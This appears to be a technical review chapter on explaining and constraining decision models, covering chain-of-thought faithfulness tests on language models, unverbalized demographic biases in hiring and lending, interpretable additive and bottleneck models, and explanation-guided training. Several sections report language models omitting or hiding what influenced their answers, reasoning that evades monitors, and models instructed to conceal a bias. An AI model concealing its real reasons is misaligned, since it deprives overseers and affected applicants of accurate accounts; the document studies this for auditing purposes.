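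Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which answered 498 questions with the same six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. One type, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, rarely had an effect. The table gives disclosure rates for the other five according to two judges.

| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search, then three models as judges |
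|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two judges disagree so much because they use different criteria. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The overall disclosure rate was 82.6% under the keyword search and 69.7% under Claude Sonnet 4. The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the keyword search (98.9%) but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%). A stricter criterion would lower the rates further. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really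 Not Explainability?* (2025), which argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, counts a disclosure only if the response makes clear that the hint caused the answer.

The disclosure rate also depends on how the hint is worded. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A disclosure rate should therefore be interpreted only in relation to the hint and judge used to measure it. Still, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and parameter count explained very little of the difference.

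Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, though much of the gap may arise because the final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short. A reviewer who sees only the final answer will miss most of the disclosures.

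Asking the model afterwards may not help either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning to make them leave an item out of a list, then asked 30,000 times why it was missing. As the title indicates, the models generally didn't attribute the omission to the inserted reasoning.

Tests on newer models show that the problem persists, so better models won't necessarily report their reasons more fully. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads Astra's reasoning and judges whether a planted change influenced its answer. The influence was harder to detect in Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that often left out the evidence. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted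 Astra's answers, but even long reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers to these questions did acknowledge the opinion more often than Sol's. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have improved in its more powerful models, but they found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

### Searching for factors nobody planted

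Hint tests show that omissions happen, but a lender needs to know which real features its model leaves out. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this search. They call a factor an *unverbalized bias* if it systematically shifts a model's decisions but the model doesn't cite it as a reason. Their method needs only black-box access:

1. Sort the applications into ten clusters of similar ones and take three from each.
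2. Show these 30 applications to a language model and have it propose factors that might sway a biased person. It never sees the audited model's responses. For each factor, it also writes instructions for adding it to an application, removing it and recognizing it in the reasoning.
3. Have another model rewrite each application in two versions that differ in the factor. For example, one version might name a different religion. A further check discards factors whose versions also differ in other ways.
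4. Discard factors that the audited model already cites in more than 30% of its responses to the original applications.
5. Compare decisions on the paired versions, starting with 200 applications and doubling the number at each stage.

For hiring, the first model proposed 260 factors. The quality check alone removed 167, and 90 entered the main search.

A factor must meet two conditions to count as an unverbalized bias. First, it must flip significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other, according to McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction. Second, the model must cite it as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs. Repeating a detail from the application doesn't count as citing it.

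Checking the results after every stage gives chance several opportunities to produce a significant result. The method therefore uses a much stricter threshold early on:

threshold = 2 × (1 − Φ(z / √t))

Here t is the share of the available applications used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the cutoff that corresponds to the final threshold. With 100 factors, the final threshold is 0.0005 and z is about 3.48. A factor tested on half of the applications would need a p-value below about 0.00000085 for the test to stop early with a finding of bias. The search also drops a factor if, after at least 25 flips, simulations give it less than a 1% chance of becoming significant. Together, these rules reduce the number of queries by about a third.

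### Results for seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table shows which applicants each model favored without citing the reason, and by how many percentage points. A range means several versions of the same test found the effect.

| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
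|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Black names 3.3 | Women 2.1; good English 3.5; formal tone 3.3 | Minorities 4.9–5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Women 5.0 | Good English 4.8; formal tone 4.4 | Minorities 4.7–5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Women 2.9 | Women 2.7–2.8; good English 2.1 | Women 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Women 2.8–3.0; Black candidates 2.8–3.4 | Women 1.5–1.7 | Women 2.6–2.7; minorities 2.6–2.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black names 2.7–3.1 | Women 2.1 | None found |
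| QwQ-32B | Women 3.1–3.7; Black candidates 3.5–5.1; Spanish speakers 4.0 | Women 2.2; minorities 2.0–2.2 | Women 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Women 2.8–5.1; Black names 3.0–3.7 | Ethnic minorities 3.7–6.0; religious minorities 3.7 | Minorities 4.6 |

Every gender effect favored women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favored the minority. Most of the résumé audits of recent models found the same pattern. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older biases, but they have no direct evidence. The less familiar findings, such as the preference for formal writing, better support automating the search, because an auditor checking only a fixed list of protected attributes would have missed them.

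The published effect sizes are more likely to be too high than too low, although the researchers describe them as lower bounds because their strict tests discard borderline cases. That reasoning applies to the number of biases, but not to their sizes, because chance has often inflated the estimates that pass a strict test, especially if the test stopped early.

### How much the religion example shows

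In one of the loan tests, the two versions of an application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, with the debt-to-income ratio as its stated reason, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 pairs, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model's stated reasons included religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

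Many of the flips in the other 87.6% probably had nothing to do with religion, so they can't all be counted as undisclosed influence. The model's responses were partly random, and the researchers collected only one for each version. The effect size and p-value imply that roughly 350 pairs flipped, about 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against it. If the 130 were noise, then about 130 of the 220 were probably noise too, which leaves about 90 decisions that religion changed. The model's responses cited religion in about 43 of the 350 pairs. If all 43 were among those 90, the responses disclosed the influence almost half of the time, well above the 30% threshold.

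That is the most favorable assumption, and the true rate could be much lower. The result for ethnicity in the same model is more convincing. Describing the applicant as an ethnic minority raised approvals by 6.0 points, but the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of flipped cases. By the same calculation, that is two or three of about 150 flipped pairs, so the model can't have disclosed more than a few percent of the decisions that ethnicity changed. In one pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564, which the model treated as a sign of possible fraud when the application described him as Caucasian but called strong when it described him as African American.

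An auditor could reduce this problem by asking the model for several decisions on each version and checking citations only where the decision consistently changes.

### The judge and the threshold

The results also depend on the model that judges whether the reasoning cites a factor. Arcuschin and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5-mini, with two human annotators on 100 responses. It matched the humans' consensus 84% of the time, while the best of the eight judges they tested reached 90%. In most of its errors, GPT-5-mini marked a factor as cited when the annotators had not, so it probably removed some real biases from the list.

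A moderately different threshold would have given similar results. Among factors that flipped at least one decision, only 8.2% had citation rates between 20% and 40%. Most were rarely cited or cited in more than half of cases.

The researchers also planted biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favor certain applicants. When they instructed the model to hide the bias, the search found it in 34 of 40 cases and missed the other six because the judge wrongly counted related words as a citation. When they instructed the model to state the bias openly, the search correctly excluded all 40 cases.

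An empty result is weaker evidence. In five repeated runs on loans with Gemma 3 12B, the search found a gender bias every time, but a bias involving minority ethnicity only twice. The search also can't find a factor that the first model never proposes.

### Citing a factor does not justify it

The search excludes factors that a model cites openly, however large their effect. In hiring, good English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, far more than any effect in the table, but the search excluded it because the model cited it in 79% of responses. Whether a preference for good English is acceptable depends on the job. A lender that openly cited an applicant's religion would still be basing its decision on a protected attribute. A factor that the model doesn't mention may still be legitimate. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" only to mean a systematic shift, and leave it to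 the user to decide whether the shift is wrong.

Grok 4.1 Fast shows how this can distort a comparison between models. It had few unverbalized biases, partly because it mentions demographics freely. In admissions, it sometimes counted an applicant's likely race in their favor. In lending, it noted demographics and called them irrelevant. Under the formal definition, such a dismissal counts as a citation, so a model could call race irrelevant, decide based on it anyway, and not have the bias listed as unverbalized. That explanation would be more misleading than one that didn't mention race. A model can also cite a proxy, such as an activity associated with one group, and the judge won't connect it to the group.

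Reasoning models may not be much better than ordinary models at disclosing these everyday influences. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built from the same base. The judge excluded 97.0% of the reasoning model's significant factors because the model cited them, and 97.2% of the ordinary model's. Each model had three unverbalized biases. Chua and Evans had earlier found a large difference on planted hints, which reasoning models acknowledged 59% of the time and other models 7%. One pair of models is limited evidence, but a good score on hint tests may be a poor guide to whether a model will disclose the influence of a name.

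### Comparing stated and real influence

The search by Arcuschin and colleagues divides factors into cited and uncited ones. Matton and colleagues instead measure how closely each factor's stated influence matches its real influence. They have a language model list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and write versions in which one concept has a different value. For each concept, they then estimate two quantities:

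- The *causal effect* is how far the model's distribution of answers moves when the concept changes. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for each changed version is the sum over the answers of p′ × log(p′/p), where p and p′ are the probabilities of an answer before and after the change. The result is then averaged over the changed versions.
- The *explanation-implied effect* is how often the model's explanations present the concept as a reason.

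Faithfulness is the correlation between the causal effect and the explanation-implied effect across the concepts in a question. In the nursing example, swapping the genders changed the probabilities from 26% and 74% to 70% and 30%. Using natural logarithms, the causal effect is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42, while the explanation-implied effect is zero.

This method can detect influences that the other search misses. If a model favors women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs to the same degree, the flips cancel out in McNemar's test, whereas the divergence counts a shift in either direction. But random variation also looks like a shift. Matton and colleagues reduce this problem with a statistical model that pools data from related concepts. They assume, for example, that gender has a similar amount of influence on the answers to different questions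 about job candidates.

The single score can still obscure the most important omission. Suppose that five concepts have effects of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the explanations cite the first four in those proportions but never cite the fifth, which is gender. The correlation between the effects and the citations is still 0.99. An auditor should therefore look at the individual concepts, as Matton and colleagues recommend. They found that explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of safety measures on a test of social bias. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

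### Training models to disclose their reasons

If a model leaves out its reasons, a developer can try to train it to include them. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, did this with two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, a model might answer that someone who stayed late to finish a colleague's report wanted to help, but change its answer when "secretly" is inserted before "stayed late". Training rewarded the model if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't.

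Before training, an insertion's influence barely correlated with whether the explanation mentioned it. Training raised the correlation to as much as 0.664 on the kinds of questions used in training, and to 0.691 on other datasets. If half of the insertions matter, and omitting one that matters is as common as mentioning one that doesn't, a correlation of 0.664 means the explanation correctly shows whether an insertion mattered about 83% of the time. The researchers checked for tricks such as copying out the whole question and found no sign of them.

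A model trained only to predict which insertions had changed its answers also learned to do so, with correlations above 0.66. But its explanations still didn't mention those insertions, even when the researchers prompted it to explain itself.

It is less clear that this would help a lender, because a model trained to disclose one kind of influence mostly failed to disclose another. In Llama, learning to disclose random words transferred somewhat to phrases stating the user's opinion, but not the reverse. Qwen showed no transfer. A model that learned to disclose inserted words might therefore still fail to disclose the influence of an applicant's ethnicity. The reward would have to cover the attributes that matter, and the developer would need paired tests to compute it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) has the more ambitious aim of testing whether models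 can learn to describe their internal mechanisms, and whether they can do so better than a method that learns to explain them from the outside.

A developer could also penalize a model for giving unwanted reasons, but Davies and Bearman warn that this pressures models to hide their intentions rather than change their behavior.

### What stated reasons are good for

Stated reasoning is still useful for oversight. In OpenAI's tests, monitors given a model's reasoning detected the target behavior much better than monitors given only its actions and final answers. Davies and Bearman consider reading the chain of thought one of the most effective ways to oversee current AI systems. Even incomplete reasoning can serve this purpose if it often contains signs of a problem.

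A model's written reasoning is probably most informative when the model has to write it out to solve the task. Planning a long series of actions may require written reasoning, but approving or rejecting an application usually doesn't, because the model can decide without writing anything. Lending and hiring are therefore among the harder cases for oversight that relies on reading a model's reasoning.

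A proxy's presence in a model's stated reasons is much better evidence than its absence. If the stated reasons for a rejection include the applicant's attendance at a women's college, the lender has a specific suspicion and can test it by changing the college and comparing the decisions. The lender still has to run this test when the reasoning doesn't mention the college.

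## Models whose structure limits how features are used

Feature attributions and stated reasons can both misrepresent how a model reached its decision. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing a model whose structure shows how it uses each feature or rules out some uses.

### Additive models and the asthma curve

An *additive model* gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. A common version also includes a few pairs of features:

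g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of two features, which a heat map can display. For a yes-or-no outcome, g converts the probability to log odds. If the baseline risk is 10%, a contribution of +1 raises it to about 23%. The curves can take almost any shape, but no term can combine more than two features, so a person can inspect the whole model as a set of graphs. The linear lending model is a special case where every curve is a straight line.

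The best-known example comes from a large research project in the mid-1990s, which tested whether machine learning could identify low-risk pneumonia patients so that doctors could treat them outside the hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But a simpler system that learned readable rules found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below average. A model that used this pattern to keep them out of the hospital would deny them the care that kept their death rate low. The researchers knew how to fix the asthma problem in the neural networks, but they couldn't tell what similar mistakes the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression instead.

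In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 pneumonia patients from that project, using 46 features and ten pairs of features. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. They suspected the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care.

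An expert can fix the asthma term by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for such edits, calls zeroing the term conservative, because it gives asthma patients an average risk when their true risk without special care may be higher. An ordinary accuracy test can't show which edit is right, because the asthma patients in the test data got intensive care too.

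Less readable models also learn such patterns. *GAM Changer* (2021) reports that boosted trees and a random forest trained on the pneumonia data learned the same questionable age pattern as the additive model, but that it was harder to detect in them.

### What an edit does to correlated features

Editing one curve leaves the others unchanged, so correlated features can't take over its role as they do after refitting. In the lending model with ten postcode flags, deleting five and refitting reduced the surviving share of the gap only from 85% to 74%. Setting those five terms to zero without refitting would reduce it to 42%, because the other five flags would keep their old coefficients.

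The protection ends when someone retrains the model. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining with features added or removed changes the curves of correlated features. Developers can sometimes make use of this. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that if developers added a suitable feature highly correlated with asthma, the retrained model would probably treat asthma itself as raising the risk.

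Even without retraining, editing one curve can have side effects, because the training algorithm fitted the others to work with it. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, measured this in an additive model that identifies people who have had a heart attack, using survey data from 442,067 Americans. At the chosen threshold, the share of heart attacks the model detected was 12.8 percentage points higher for men than for women. Setting every term that involved sex to zero reduced the gap to 4.3 points, but it also reduced specificity, the share of people without a heart attack whom the model cleared, from 67.9% to 64.8%.

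Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to proxies for sex and conclude that proxies account for most of the disparity. Their figures don't support "most", since removing the sex terms closed two-thirds of the gap. Removing them may even have overcorrected, so that the model now missed more of the men's heart attacks. Shrinking the terms instead left a gap of almost the same size (4.1 points), and a version adjusted to treat the sexes equally had a specificity between those of the models with shrunken and removed terms. The adjusted version had a gap of 1.0 point, but it requires each patient's sex as an input, which a lender may not be allowed to use.

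### Monotonic constraints

A developer can also restrict the direction of a feature's effect. A score is *monotonic* in income if raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the score:

f(income, other features) ≤ f(higher income, other features)

Suppose a lender has the same number of past applicants at each of four income levels, and a flexible model reproduces the average score at each level. Applicants earning $50,000 happened to score lower on average than those earning $40,000. A least-squares fit whose predicted score must not fall as income rises gives both groups the same score, the average of their two averages.

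| Income | Score without the constraint | Score with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 60 | 60 |
| $40,000 | 66 | 64 |
| $50,000 | 62 | 64 |
| $60,000 | 70 | 70 |

Popular software for boosted trees enforces the rule by restricting how trees can split the data and what values they can assign. Penalizing violations during training is a weaker method. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, notes that penalties reduce violations but do not guarantee that the model follows the rule, and that the remaining violations are hard to audit.

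Monotonicity constraints usually reduce accuracy only slightly. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) compared boosted trees with and without these constraints on five public credit datasets. For example, the constrained models could not lower the predicted risk of default when debt rose relative to income. The average loss in AUC ranged from 0.1% on more than a million consumer loans, with three constrained features, to 2.4% on about 10,000 Polish companies, with 41 constrained features. On the Polish data, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities also rose by 12.9%, so a lender that uses these probabilities to set prices should check this error as well as the AUC.

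Constraining each feature separately can still let a model weigh features unreasonably against each other. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) describes a credit model that counts short and long payment delays in separate columns. Even if more delays of either kind lower the score, a long delay could lower it less than a short one, which would reward a customer for paying even later. Preventing this requires a further constraint that compares the effects of the two columns.

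Monotonic constraints do little about proxies. The lending model refitted without the column for group G satisfies the income rule, because each extra point of income adds one point to the score, but it still penalizes members of G through their postcodes. The lender could forbid the postcode flag from lowering the score, which here would have the same effect as deleting the flag, but would first have to recognize the flag as a proxy. Constraints can still reduce some disparities. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020), they reduced differences between poverty levels in a model of funding proposals, though by less with 28 features than with two.

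### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organizations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly would make that model unnecessary, because people could use the explanation instead. Any other explanation is wrong for some cases, and its users don't know which.

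An explanation can also predict a model's outputs using features the model doesn't use. The news organization ProPublica accused COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, of depending on race because a simple approximation of its scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age, criminal history and other features that correlate with race. The approximation may therefore show that the scores contain information about race, but not that COMPAS uses race directly.

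COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a short list of rules that a learning algorithm produced from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses
- anyone with more than three prior offenses

It predicts no arrest for everyone else, and its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. A simple model is also easier to apply correctly. If clerks enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

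Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested two common explanation methods on their additive model, whose most important features they could calculate exactly. LIME got about four of the top ten features wrong, however much computation they allowed. A version of SHAP approached the correct ranking only after hundreds of samples.

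However, a readable model can still base decisions on a protected attribute. For example, the first rule in Rudin's example uses sex. Readers may also see a proxy without recognizing it. In the loan experiment, participants did not recognize women's colleges as a proxy.

Some models that count as interpretable are hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the graphs for pairs of features in standard additive models are often so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know, and proposes restricting the graphs to simple shapes. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts whether patients will return to the hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can read the few terms that matter most for one patient, but nobody is likely to check them all.

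### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. The table below gives AUCs from the two medical studies.

| Task | Logistic regression | Additive model | Best boosted trees | Best tabular foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.8432 | 0.8576 | 0.8493 | not tested |
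| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.7523 | 0.7833 | 0.7835 | not tested |
| Past heart attack | 0.8405 | 0.8430 | 0.8439 | 0.8440 |

*Tabular foundation models* are neural networks trained on many tables, often synthetic. Given a new table, they use its labeled rows as examples and predict the labels of the other rows without further training.

In the heart attack study, the choice of features affected AUC far more than the choice of model. The full survey data include whether a person has had an angina diagnosis or a chest scan, which often follow from heart disease. Removing these two features lowered the AUC of all ten models by about 0.05, while the best and worst models differed by less than 0.005. An organization that chooses a less readable model to raise AUC by 0.001 may gain less than it would from reviewing its features carefully.

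Broader comparisons are less favorable to additive models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 datasets and ranked models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. On the October 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a tuned additive model scores 1,220, tuned XGBoost (a standard form of boosted trees) 1,336, and the leading foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, 1,957. The additive model should therefore lose to XGBoost on about 66% of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on almost 99%.

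Elo measures how often a model wins, but not by how much. The leaderboard also estimates that switching to the best method for each dataset would cut error by an average of 21% for users of the additive model, 18% for XGBoost and 4% for Kumo-Tabular. Rudin's claim therefore still holds up fairly well against boosted trees, but much less well against the newest foundation models. The heart attack study doesn't contradict this, since it tested older foundation models on a single task. Because the gap varies so much between datasets, Rudin's weaker proposal now seems more practical. Lenders and hospitals would have to measure, on their own data, how much accuracy they lose by using an interpretable model.

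Researchers are also trying to make foundation models easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last layer of such models so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The modified models performed as well as existing ones on 55 datasets. A loan officer could see which past borrowers most influenced a prediction. But the earlier layers determine which borrowers are treated as similar, and they could still use postcode to do so.

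### Concept bottleneck models

Additive models are impractical for raw images, because the effect of a single pixel means little to a person. A *concept bottleneck model* instead makes its decision in two steps:

predicted concepts = g(image)

decision = f(predicted concepts)

The first step might estimate whether an X-ray shows a cloudy area or fluid around the lungs, and the second would use only those estimates to predict pneumonia. The second step receives no estimate of the hospital or the metal token, so in principle they can affect the prediction only by changing the other estimates. A radiologist can also correct a wrong estimate and see how the prediction changes.

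In practice, the concepts often carry more information than their names suggest, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose the model gives "cloudy area" a probability of 0.90 when an image comes from Mount Sinai and 0.80 when a similar image comes from NIH. Both values mean that a cloudy area is probably present, but the second step can use the difference to identify the hospital. Training both steps together encourages this because it improves the final predictions. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes leakage as a form of shortcut learning.

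Accurate concepts can leak too. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage doesn't directly harm accuracy, so an ordinary test won't reveal it.

A more direct test compares how much the predicted concepts and the true concepts reveal about the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

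I(predicted concept; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A predicted concept can also contain extra information about other concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both kinds of leakage in four designs, with one training run for each.

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
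|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concepts (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

CEM represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number, which gives it more room for hidden information. The energy-based model has a very low leakage score only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the score is no evidence that it keeps proxies out. An auditor has to check that the decision passes through the concepts before measuring what they leak.

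The simplest fix is to round each concept to yes or no before the second step. In the X-ray example, 0.90 and 0.80 would both become "yes", and the difference between the hospitals would disappear. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* reports that yes-or-no concepts still leak, though less. Ten such concepts can form 1,024 combinations, so the pattern of a model's errors could reveal the hospital.

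*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two other tests for leakage. In the first, the researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or the answer, and retrain the model. If it still predicts well, information must be bypassing the labels. In the second, they replace the model's concept estimates with the true values. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on other information in the estimates. The paper's own design, which models how concepts occur together, showed no sign of leakage. A design called LF-CBM leaked strongly, because its second step could infer the answer from the exact strength of each concept.

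Some designs let the second step use other information from the image because the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that restricting these models to their concepts can make them much less accurate. Allowing the extra information is reasonable when accuracy is the main goal. But a hospital that adopted a bottleneck to keep out proxies would lose that protection, because it couldn't tell whether the extra accuracy came from a missing medical sign or from the model recognizing the scanner. Adding the missing sign to the list of concepts would be safer, although someone would have to label it in the training images.

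### Text models that decide from one passage

Text models can use a similar two-step design. A selector reads the whole loan application and picks a short passage, and a second component decides from that passage alone. The passage therefore contains everything the second component used.

But the selector processes the whole application, so its choice of passage can leak information about the rest. Suppose two applications both mention a missed payment and a steady job, and differ only in the applicant's college. The selector might pick the missed payment for the graduate of a women's college and the steady job for the other applicant. The second component would reject the first and approve the second without receiving the college as input, and each decision would come with a relevant passage. Training both components together can also produce a cruder code, in which the selector picks a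 comma in applications to approve and a full stop in applications to reject.

An auditor can test for this problem by changing the college and checking whether the selected passage changes. The developer can also remove names and colleges before the selector reads the application, though other details may still reveal them. A fixed rule, such as always passing on the repayment history, prevents the choice of passage from carrying information about the applicant, but the second component will miss relevant evidence elsewhere in the application.

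## Training a model to match approved explanations

A developer who wants to keep an ordinary neural network, without an additive structure or a bottleneck, can build the approved reasons into its training. In *explanation-guided learning*, a person marks which parts of each training input count as evidence, or which parts don't, and training penalizes the model when its own explanation points elsewhere. For pneumonia, a radiologist might outline the lungs, and any attribution on the metal token in the corner would then raise the loss. Most versions minimize

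total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The prediction loss is the ordinary training error, and the explanation loss measures how far the model's feature attributions are from the marks. The weight λ sets the balance between them. When λ is zero, the marks have no effect, and when it is very high, the model stops learning to predict.

### Penalizing the slope of irrelevant features

Much of the later work builds on Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They used the simplest attribution, the *input gradient*, which is the model's slope at the case in question. Its main advantage is speed, because training has to recompute the explanations at every step. On small images of digits, LIME took about 1.5 seconds per explanation and the gradient about 0.00005 seconds. The loss is

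−Σᵢ log pᵢ + λ₁ Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ × slopeᵢⱼ)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term uses pᵢ, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for case i, so confident correct answers add little to the loss. The second term uses Aᵢⱼ, which is 1 if a person has marked feature j of case i as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The slope is the rate at which the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes changes with that feature. The third term is a standard penalty on large weights θ, which keeps the model simple. The loss has no term that favors steep slopes on relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how steep they should be.

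Suppose an X-ray has two features, a shadow on the lung and a token from a particular hospital, each coded +1 if present and −1 if absent. In the training data they always agree, and both are present in every pneumonia patient. One model computes the log odds of pneumonia as shadow + 2 × token, and another computes them as 3 × shadow. Both models give a training patient with pneumonia log odds of 3, or a probability of 0.953. With two classes, the slope for the token is its weight times (1 − 2p). This is 2 × (1 − 1.905) = −1.81 in the first model and zero in the second. The table shows each model's loss for this patient with λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.0001.

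| Term | Shadow + 2 × token | 3 × shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 0.0486 | 0.0486 |
| Penalty on the token's slope | 0.0328 | 0 |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |
| Total | 0.0819 | 0.0495 |

Without the middle row, the first model would score slightly better, because the penalty on large weights is smaller when the weight is spread over both features. With that row, the second model scores clearly better. For a patient who has the shadow but not the token, the first model gives a 27% chance of pneumonia and the second gives 95%.

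Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a gray square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in testing it was random. Without the penalty, the network's test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% on ordinary digits. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored the ordinary accuracy. The method also worked on a small table of breast cancer data to which they had added four flower measurements that revealed the answer. Removing those measurements from the test data lowered accuracy from 92% to 81% for a network trained without the penalty, but hardly changed it for one trained with the penalty.

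Choosing λ₁ is difficult because a validation set usually contains the same shortcut as the training data, so tuning on it favors a weight of zero. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

### When a flat slope hides a large effect

The penalty applies only at the training points, so a model's output can be flat at those points and steep between them. Suppose a token's brightness t runs from 0 to 1 and a network adds 4 × (3t² − 2t³) to the log odds of pneumonia. The slope is 24t(1 − t), which is zero at both 0 and 1. If every training X-ray has either no token or a fully bright one, the penalty is zero, yet adding the token raises the log odds by 4, enough to raise a patient's predicted probability of pneumonia from 12% to 88%. A postcode flag takes only the values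 0 and 1, so a flexible lending model could likewise rely on it with no penalty, but a linear model couldn't because its slope is the same everywhere.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) showed in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that penalizing slopes works across the whole range of inputs only if something else forces the model to be very smooth, which also weakens its response to real evidence. They instead changed the marked pixels during training and required the model to keep giving the right answer. This works less well when the marked region is large. In their linear example, D marked features each reveal the answer exactly, and one legitimate feature reveals it with a noise variance of 1/K. After training with random changes, the legitimate feature has a weight of only K/(K + D). If K is 10, that weight is about 91% with one marked feature and 1% with a thousand.

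The two methods complement each other. On a harder version of the digits, where the decoy filled half the image, training with the slope penalty alone gave 72.5% accuracy, training against the strongest changes a search could find gave 67.6%, and combining them gave 96.9%.

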